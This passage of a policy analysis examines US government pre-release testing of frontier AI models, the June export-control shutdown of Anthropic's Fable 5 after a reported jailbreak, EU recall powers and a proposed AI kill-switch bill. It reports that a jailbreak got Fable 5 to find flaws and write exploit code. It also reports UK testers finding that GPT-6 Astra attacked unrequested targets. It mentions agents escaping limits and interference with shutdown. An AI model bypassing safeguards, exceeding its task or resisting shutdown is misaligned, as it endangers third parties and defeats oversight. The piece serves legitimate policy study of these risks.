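The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the process. The process starts with a classified benchmark, a scored set of tasks that measures a model's cyber capabilities. The agencies also decide how well a model must do to count as a covered frontier model. Such a benchmark might ask a model to find an unknown flaw in a program or take over a simulated company network, but the government hasn't said what its own contains.

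The Director of the NSA then decides whether a model is covered. Under the order, the Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but makes the decision alone. Designation creates no legal duties for the developer, but it allows the voluntary steps that follow.

Next, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. In the text published in the Federal Register, this period comes before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Some news reports, including The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, put it before public release instead. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March and to the public on 31 March, the government could have it from 30 January under the order. If the 30 days came before public release, the government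 would get the model on 1 March, the same day as the partners, and the period would never begin for a model released only to partners.

The head start is valuable because agencies can use the model as well as test it. A model that finds flaws in software can help the government repair its own systems before others look for the same flaws. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gives only three days' access also complies with the order. The order calls for protecting the developer's secrets, but the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become a target.

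The developer and the government can then choose trusted partners together, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order directs CISA to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to covered models where appropriate.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, but it does not ban it either, because the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5. The order also creates no rights that a developer can enforce in court. A developer whose model goes through testing without trouble therefore has no guarantee that the government will not restrict the model later.

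### The framework of August 2026

The order left the practical details to a voluntary framework. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 3 August) reported that a White House official had confirmed the framework was final. On 4 August, officials discussed it with companies that reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article relaying Axios's reporting. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies had not seen the details before the meeting. Both accounts can be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the final version. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations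 already under way.

Most public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that it covers the leading closed models from US developers and exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that a closed model is covered if it shows state-of-the-art cyber capabilities on benchmarks. Ramkumar's sources thought companies and the White House might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. They expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX, which now owns the Grok models.

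Like the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, a state-of-the-art test may stop covering a dangerous model once others overtake it.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which also relays Axios's reporting, describes a stricter review than the order does. It says that developers' models go into secure environments where several officials have access, and that for 30 days the developer's own staff face limits on using them. If this is accurate, the review would delay internal use as well as release. The order contains no such limit, and one second-hand account is weak evidence that the framework does.

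The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It does not appear to have published it since, or a list of the companies that have joined. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say whether they took part, and attending a briefing doesn't commit a company to anything. The clearest confirmation that a company has taken part comes from Sam Altman, who said in early September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review.

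### What CAISI's agreements add

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, when it made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had made agreements too, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

According to Jurnalul's Romanian-language article *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, the newer agreements provide for technical tests, joint research and work on good practice, and cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The executive order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it by agreement.

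When CAISI tests a version with some safeguards removed, the results also suggest what someone who stole the weights could do with the model. The Congressional Research Service says companies in the order's framework may also face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own attempts to make it misbehave.

Testers of AI agents also need a record of each step the agent took. In a November Associated Press article, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake, such as paying with somebody else's card. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world, even in cases this simple.

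Testers can tell a developer what they found and suggest changes, but they depend on the developer to act.

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the order | UK AISI agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Major new models from developers that have signed | Closed US models with leading cyber capabilities | Models from major developers |
| Risks | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber | Range of capabilities and safeguards |
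| Access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Usually before release |
| Results | Public assessments stopped in June 2026 | No duty to publish | Publishes some findings |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

### Two releases in September

Ramkumar reported on 4 August that OpenAI had delayed its latest class of tools while the administration completed the framework. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model had reached Critical, the higher cyber level in the company's policy. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical. On 3 September it began giving Astra to selected organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

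OpenAI decided which risk level applied, when each group of customers got access and which safeguards to use. The released version refuses advanced cyber requests. The US government reviewed the model at some point before the release, and Altman called the process "productive". The briefing on the framework and the start of the rollout were 30 days apart, long enough for a full-length review, but neither OpenAI nor the government has said when the review took place, what the testers found or whether the company changed anything as a result.

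UK AISI also tested Astra before release, and it did publish findings. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the institute had tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, reaching targets outside its task by tampering with software those targets relied on. Customers learned this more than three weeks after the rollout began, but they could still take precautions with the model.

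Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 had a much longer limited release. The company launched it on 1 September for approved US organisations only. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting. The government thus had some influence over how quickly access expanded, although Anthropic has not said whether officials proposed or rejected particular organisations.

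### What if a developer declines?

Major developers can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that even if they do take part, a review might be too short to find the risks. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations criticised the voluntary approach, writing that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow. They asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

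One reply is that declining is riskier than it looks. Industry executives told *The Wall Street Journal* that it would be risky to skip the review, particularly if safety concerns came up later. A simple model shows when this is enough to make a developer take part. Suppose the review delays a release by t days, and each day costs the developer v. The government may later restrict the model, which would cost S. The chance of this is p₀ if the developer skips the review and p₁ if it takes part. Taking part pays when:

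(p₀ − p₁) × S > t × v

If a developer loses 1 unit for each day of delay and 60 units from a restriction, a review that causes a 10-day delay must reduce the chance of a restriction by more than 10/60, or about 17 percentage points, for the developer to benefit. If the developer would have spent those days on its own tests anyway, the review causes no delay and any reduction is enough.

But a developer that expects its model to do badly may think that the review will make a restriction more likely (p₁ > p₀), in which case it does better to stay away. A voluntary scheme can therefore attract developers with little to hide and miss the model that most needs testing. This is a good reason to make testing compulsory even if every leading developer takes part today.

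In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a partial remedy that would require developers to pass a security review to be eligible for government contracts. The requirement would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute for training frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. These companies could still decline the review, but would lose access to those contracts. The group also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

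Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, rejects compulsory rules. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He has a point about fixed technical standards, since a list of hacking tasks written into law would soon be out of date. But Congress could require developers to submit their models and let an agency update the tests, much as the NSA already can with its classified benchmark. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wants a predictable process set by statute. He argues that a voluntary framework for closed models alone concentrates the uncertainty on a few companies.

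The exemption for open-weight models leaves a different gap, because it removes early testing from models that their developers can't recall. Government testers can download these models on the day they come out, but by then everyone else can too. Dario Amodei wants compulsory reviews for open and closed models alike. The administration's supporters can answer that open models still lag behind the best closed ones and that American open models help the country compete with China. Cairncross said such models have a "tremendous" role. Chinese developers would also be unlikely to volunteer for a US review.

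### Setting the standard and applying it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu, argues that the order gives the NSA's director too much authority. The director helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. A dangerous model may reach partners before the government has seen it if the benchmark is too hard, while harmless models face delays if it is too easy.

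Under the order, three departments develop the benchmark, and the director must consult several more people before deciding. Mistakes also harm developers less than they would under a licensing law, because a developer can ignore a designation. Neither point answers the main objection, because the people the director consults all work for the same administration, and a developer can't easily challenge a score on a test it hasn't seen.

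Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are non-profit organisations that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. An assessor would examine the model, but officials with security clearance would make the final decision. The government already uses a similar procedure, called FedRAMP, to approve cloud services for its agencies.

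An extra assessor adds time and cost. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they do depend on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The proposal would therefore protect the tests from commercial pressure better than from political pressure. Even so, a second technical team could find errors in the benchmark without the benchmark having to be published.

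Critics also object to how much of the process is secret. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Officials had previewed it mainly to large companies and left out most smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Exempt open-source developers may have little need for the details, but a small company with a closed model has more to lose because it may have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

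Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that secrecy also defeats the purpose of testing. When the government approves a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model was safe or its developer had friends in government. They will have the same doubts when the government restricts a model.

The order requires a classified test, which partly explains the secrecy, according to ABC Color's *La Casa Blanca planea mantener en secreto su marco sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Paraguayan article that relays Axios. Even Homeland Security News Wire accepts that some details should stay classified. But classification doesn't explain why the White House keeps the unclassified parts private. An official told Axios only that the White House does not necessarily publish everything unclassified. The official also said it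 was working with many more companies than the three best-known ones.

The government could publish how the review works, which kinds of skill it tests and who conducts it, while keeping the tasks secret. In July, the Commerce Department's standards institute, CAISI's parent body, launched a programme that tests models on data withheld from developers.

### Choosing trusted partners

The order sets no criteria for trusted partners. A company that wants early access to a model, perhaps because it runs a power grid, can't find out how to qualify, and one that gets access can't easily show that it deserved it.

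The number of partners matters as well as their quality. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance of letting an attacker get at the model. With n partners, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 10% with 10 partners and 63% with 100, if the risks are independent. More partners can also find and repair more flaws before general release. The best choices are organisations whose software many others rely on, since one repair then protects many users. A rural hospital strongly needs protection but may have nobody who can use a frontier model to look for flaws, so it might gain more from a repair by its software supplier.

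Liu proposes that the standards institute publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function and might include the systems it runs, its ability to repair flaws and its protection against intruders. The government and the developer would still have room for judgement, but a rejected applicant could see what to improve. Public criteria would also make it harder for officials to reward political allies, although officials could still favour allies that qualify.

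There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the partners' names secret, since attackers would learn from a published list where to look for a powerful model, but that argument doesn't apply to the criteria.

### CAISI's budget and independence

If CAISI spent its entire $10 million yearly budget on testing 20 models, it would have $500,000 for each, while its British counterpart's budget would allow about $4 million each. The contract proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover developers that spend at least $100 million on training compute, ten times CAISI's budget. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and responsibility.

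The executive order gives agencies new work but relies on existing funds, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it doesn't make clear what resources they will have for the benchmark. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute repairs, but the Treasury did not specifically request money for it in its 2027 budget. Early access is less useful if agencies find flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

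CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April, the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. His replacement left after a few months. As of November, the head of its parent institute was still acting as director.

In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report published in Hindustan Times. Officials also had CAISI remove its announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some in the administration resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

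The halt lasted longer than that reason would suggest. The administration finished the framework by 1 August, but CAISI, by then called CAISSI, had still not resumed publication in November. It continues to issue general guidance. In October, it worked with the NSA and CISA to publish ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that escape their limits during training or tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers can use this guidance, but it gives the public no information about how a particular model performed.

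Reuters reported on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials were due to start reporting to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think CAISSI could gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

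A tester that reports directly to the White House can warn officials quickly, which matters when a review lasts at most 30 days. But if the tester publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether officials ignored a warning. CAISSI's closer reporting line would be less worrying if it could again publish its assessments, with dangerous details removed.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, questioned what role government testing still has when officials also encourage companies to hire their own auditors. One answer is that the government has secret intelligence about attackers that a private auditor may never see. A developer can also replace a private auditor whose findings it dislikes. It can refuse to work with CAISSI, but it can't replace it with a more lenient government tester.

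### Whether the United States tests first

In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays its story. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

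A senior US official said that the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners abroad got access. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The companies had to choose between turning away an experienced tester and displeasing the White House.

It is hard to tell how much the request changed their behaviour. UK AISI tested Astra before release, which is consistent with the policy if US agencies had already tested it, but it had no access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic declined to comment on the Politico report, so it is unclear whether the request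 was the reason.

The American argument is strongest for a model that can find flaws in widely used software, because each new group with access is another possible source of leaks. It is weaker for testing in general, because a second team can catch what the first one missed. The British government replied that these risks "do not stop at national borders".

Testing in sequence also takes longer. If US agencies need 30 days and British agencies need 15, the developer must wait 45 days for both, compared with 30 if they test at the same time. If the US tests first and the developer has committed to releasing on day 35, the British would have only five days. Whichever country tests second is likely to lose the most testing time when the schedule is tight.

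On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal of the American position. But ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, and the announcement does not settle whether US agencies still test models first. Narayan was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

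## Withdrawing a model after release

Tests before release can miss a flaw that users find within days. The developer can then repair the safeguards while the model stays on sale, restrict who may use the model, or switch it off. A government may prefer a different option, as the US government did in June 2026 when it disagreed with Anthropic over Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Congress had not written a procedure for withdrawing an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. The EU's AI Act has such a procedure, and two members of Congress have proposed one for the United States.

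### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected partners. By Friday, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

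Officials called Anthropic that Friday. In the first call, they gave no details and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Later that day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

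The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they lived. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so every customer lost access, including the UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the models. Companies also had to look for hidden uses of the models. The National Law Review pointed out that a firm's software might automatically send requests from its foreign staff to Anthropic's newest model.

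### What the two sides dispute

Administration officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Officials said the company had dismissed their concerns, even though they had told it that this release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409. A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls.

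People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

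The two accounts of the phone calls are easier to reconcile if Anthropic was willing to repair the safeguards but not to take the model down during the repairs. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But Sacks asked Anthropic to either fix the model or withdraw it, so the two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused both.

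The technical evidence on Anthropic's side comes only from Anthropic. The company says that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. From this it concludes that the jailbreak gave access to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Amazon declined to share details of its discussions with the government.

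Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A jailbreak that researchers demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. To find out, a tester could take 100 flaws that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models can't, then count how many Fable 5 exploits when jailbroken. A count of two would support Anthropic's description, and a count of 80 would support the government's.

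The government's own testers might have been able to settle this. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

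Anthropic is the only source for that account of CAISI's view. If it is accurate, CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong in general but worried about one weakness, or it may have reached its view only after the order. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June, so outsiders can't tell.

Officials didn't need to be certain to have a reason to act. Suppose a shutdown costs users 10 units a day, and a jailbreak that opened all of the model's hacking abilities would do 200 units of harm a day. A shutdown is then better than doing nothing if there is more than a 5% chance that the jailbreak is that serious. But suppose Anthropic could instead block every request about cybersecurity at a cost of 1 unit a day, and this would prevent 90% of the harm. If p is the chance that the jailbreak is serious, the daily expected costs are:

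- do nothing: 200p
- block cybersecurity requests: 1 + 20p
- shut the model down: 10

At a 10% chance, these come to 20, 3 and 10. Blocking is the best choice as long as the chance is below 45%. On these assumptions, the government had good reason to demand something quickly, but would have needed strong evidence to justify a full shutdown.

### How the export order worked

The Commerce Department normally publishes a rule when it creates an export control. An "is informed" letter is quicker: the department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes privately to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports, and the requirement takes effect immediately. The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes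 the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Decisions on ordinary licence applications also involve the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not require their formal approval and that this one had no interagency review. The procedure suits an emergency, but it gives few people a chance to notice a mistake.

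Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

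The second provision fits the order poorly because it names particular countries, while the order covered all non-Americans, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown does accept that public reports support the government's concern, and a model that can find unknown flaws in software would clearly interest a foreign intelligence service.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in California can therefore count as exporting them to India. Rozenshtein warned that the order might exclude some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

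### Why using a model may not be an export

Whether the order was lawful depends on what the foreign user receives. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, because anyone who has a copy can run the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some weights under export control, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Customers who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.

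Access is harder to treat as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS rule explaining that potential access to technology does not count as a release unless it reveals the technology itself. BIS had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown infers from this that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control such access, although Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

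The government could reply that someone with enough access can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers can, with a lot of work, recover a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. The comparison is weaker if distillation is cheaper and more reliable than reverse engineering. Even so, distillation takes a very large number of the model's answers, so the risk would better justify limiting heavy use than banning someone from asking one question.

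A model's answers could also be controlled technology themselves. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so detailed instructions for using a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the company would clearly have released them to the user. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, and the order also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as correcting a cover letter. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

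No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority and asked the court to set the order aside. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

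The government can therefore make the same legal claim again. An order that lasts 18 days may end before a judge can rule on it, even if it seriously harms a company that depends on the model. BIS could make future controls more predictable by publishing technical criteria for all developers. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, an existing category for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently.

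### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Fable 5 remained restricted until Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and it went back on sale the next day.

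Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards and the reported jailbreak was in Fable 5. This sequence makes sense if the government trusted the people on its list more than it trusted Fable 5's classifiers. A developer can check 100 organisations by hand, but for a product with hundreds of millions of users it has to rely mainly on technical safeguards.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Suppose users send 10 million programming requests a day, of which 1,000 use the jailbreak. If the classifier blocks 99% of those and an extra 0.1% of the harmless requests, it stops 990 jailbreak attempts and about 10,000 more harmless requests. That may be a good trade if the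 attempts are dangerous, but the classifier prevents very little harm if Anthropic is right that weaker models can do the same work.

Blocked requests still go to an older model, Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws and produced the same exploit in Anthropic's own tests. A user may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8 unless its own safeguards refuse the request. The repair protects the public mainly if the jailbreak could also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, and Anthropic denies that it could have.

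Sobhan reported Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help the testers. It further promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government research.

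The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its promises. This makes the promises stronger in practice than an ordinary voluntary commitment, because Anthropic knows how damaging another shutdown would be. But phrases such as "if circumstances change" leave the department a lot of discretion, so Anthropic can't be sure that keeping its promises will protect it.

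Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Representative Pramila Jayapal objected to ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised the use of private letters in place of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

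### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute in June was partly about how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone withdraws a model. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
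- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could obtain the technique.

The disputed jailbreak might score as follows if each criterion runs from 0 to 3. The scores are illustrative, and neither side has endorsed them.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models could do the same | 3: it opened up Mythos 5's full hacking abilities |
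| Breadth | 1: it worked for one narrow kind of task | 3: it worked for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | 2: the request was simple, but an attack takes more work | 2: the same |
| Discoverability | 1: specialists found it and did not publish it | 2: six companies found it |
| Sum, out of 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Product, out of 81 | 0 | 36 |

Anthropic describes the jailbreak as little more than a request to repair some code. This description helps its case on breadth but hurts it on the last two criteria, because many people could find and use the technique if it is that simple.

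Anthropic's outline doesn't specify how to combine the scores. Adding the scores based on Anthropic's account makes the jailbreak look moderately serious, but multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying makes more sense for capability gain, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm, however easy it is to use.

Most of the disagreement in June concerned the first two rows, which depend on facts that only a few people could check. A shared scale would therefore work better with a rule on who tests a jailbreak and how soon. Developers benefit from low scores for their own models, and a competitor that reports a jailbreak may benefit from a high score. The scale does not bind the government, but Anthropic says it will start protective measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one criminals are already using to cause devastating damage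 to power grids or banks.

### The EU's power to recall a model

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems generally, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping a system from reaching new customers, and recall as getting it back from existing customers or disabling it. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, a recall means switching off access.

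The Commission can start by demanding documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model for this purpose. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce it. It can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate.

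A developer that ignores what the Act calls a "request" risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

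These enforcement powers took effect about seven weeks after the US order to Anthropic. In a similar case, the Commission could ask whether a developer had done enough to reduce the risk of misuse, without having to treat a conversation with a chatbot as an export. Its decision would cover the EU market, and developers could keep serving people elsewhere because they can usually tell which country a customer is in more easily than the customer's nationality. The procedure's main weakness in an emergency is that an evaluation and a dialogue might take weeks, while a working jailbreak can spread in hours.

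### The AI Kill Switch Act

Some members of Congress want a faster procedure with limits written into law. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) argues that the government had to improvise in June with a trade tool that offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. The partial return of Mythos 5 fell between the two, but it came two weeks after the order.

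The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the model down. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. If a cloud provider charges $2 an hour for a chip like the one described earlier, which averages 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold in FLOP rises as prices fall, doubling if they halve, whereas the EU and California thresholds are fixed.

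A company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If that revenue must come from a single model, the bill would not cover new models. Fable 5 was three days old on 12 June and had earned nothing in 2025. Congress could avoid this by counting revenue from all of a company's AI models. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could also revise the definitions, which the bill requires it to update every year.

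The department could order a company to act after any of these incidents, as long as it happened outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interferes with it;
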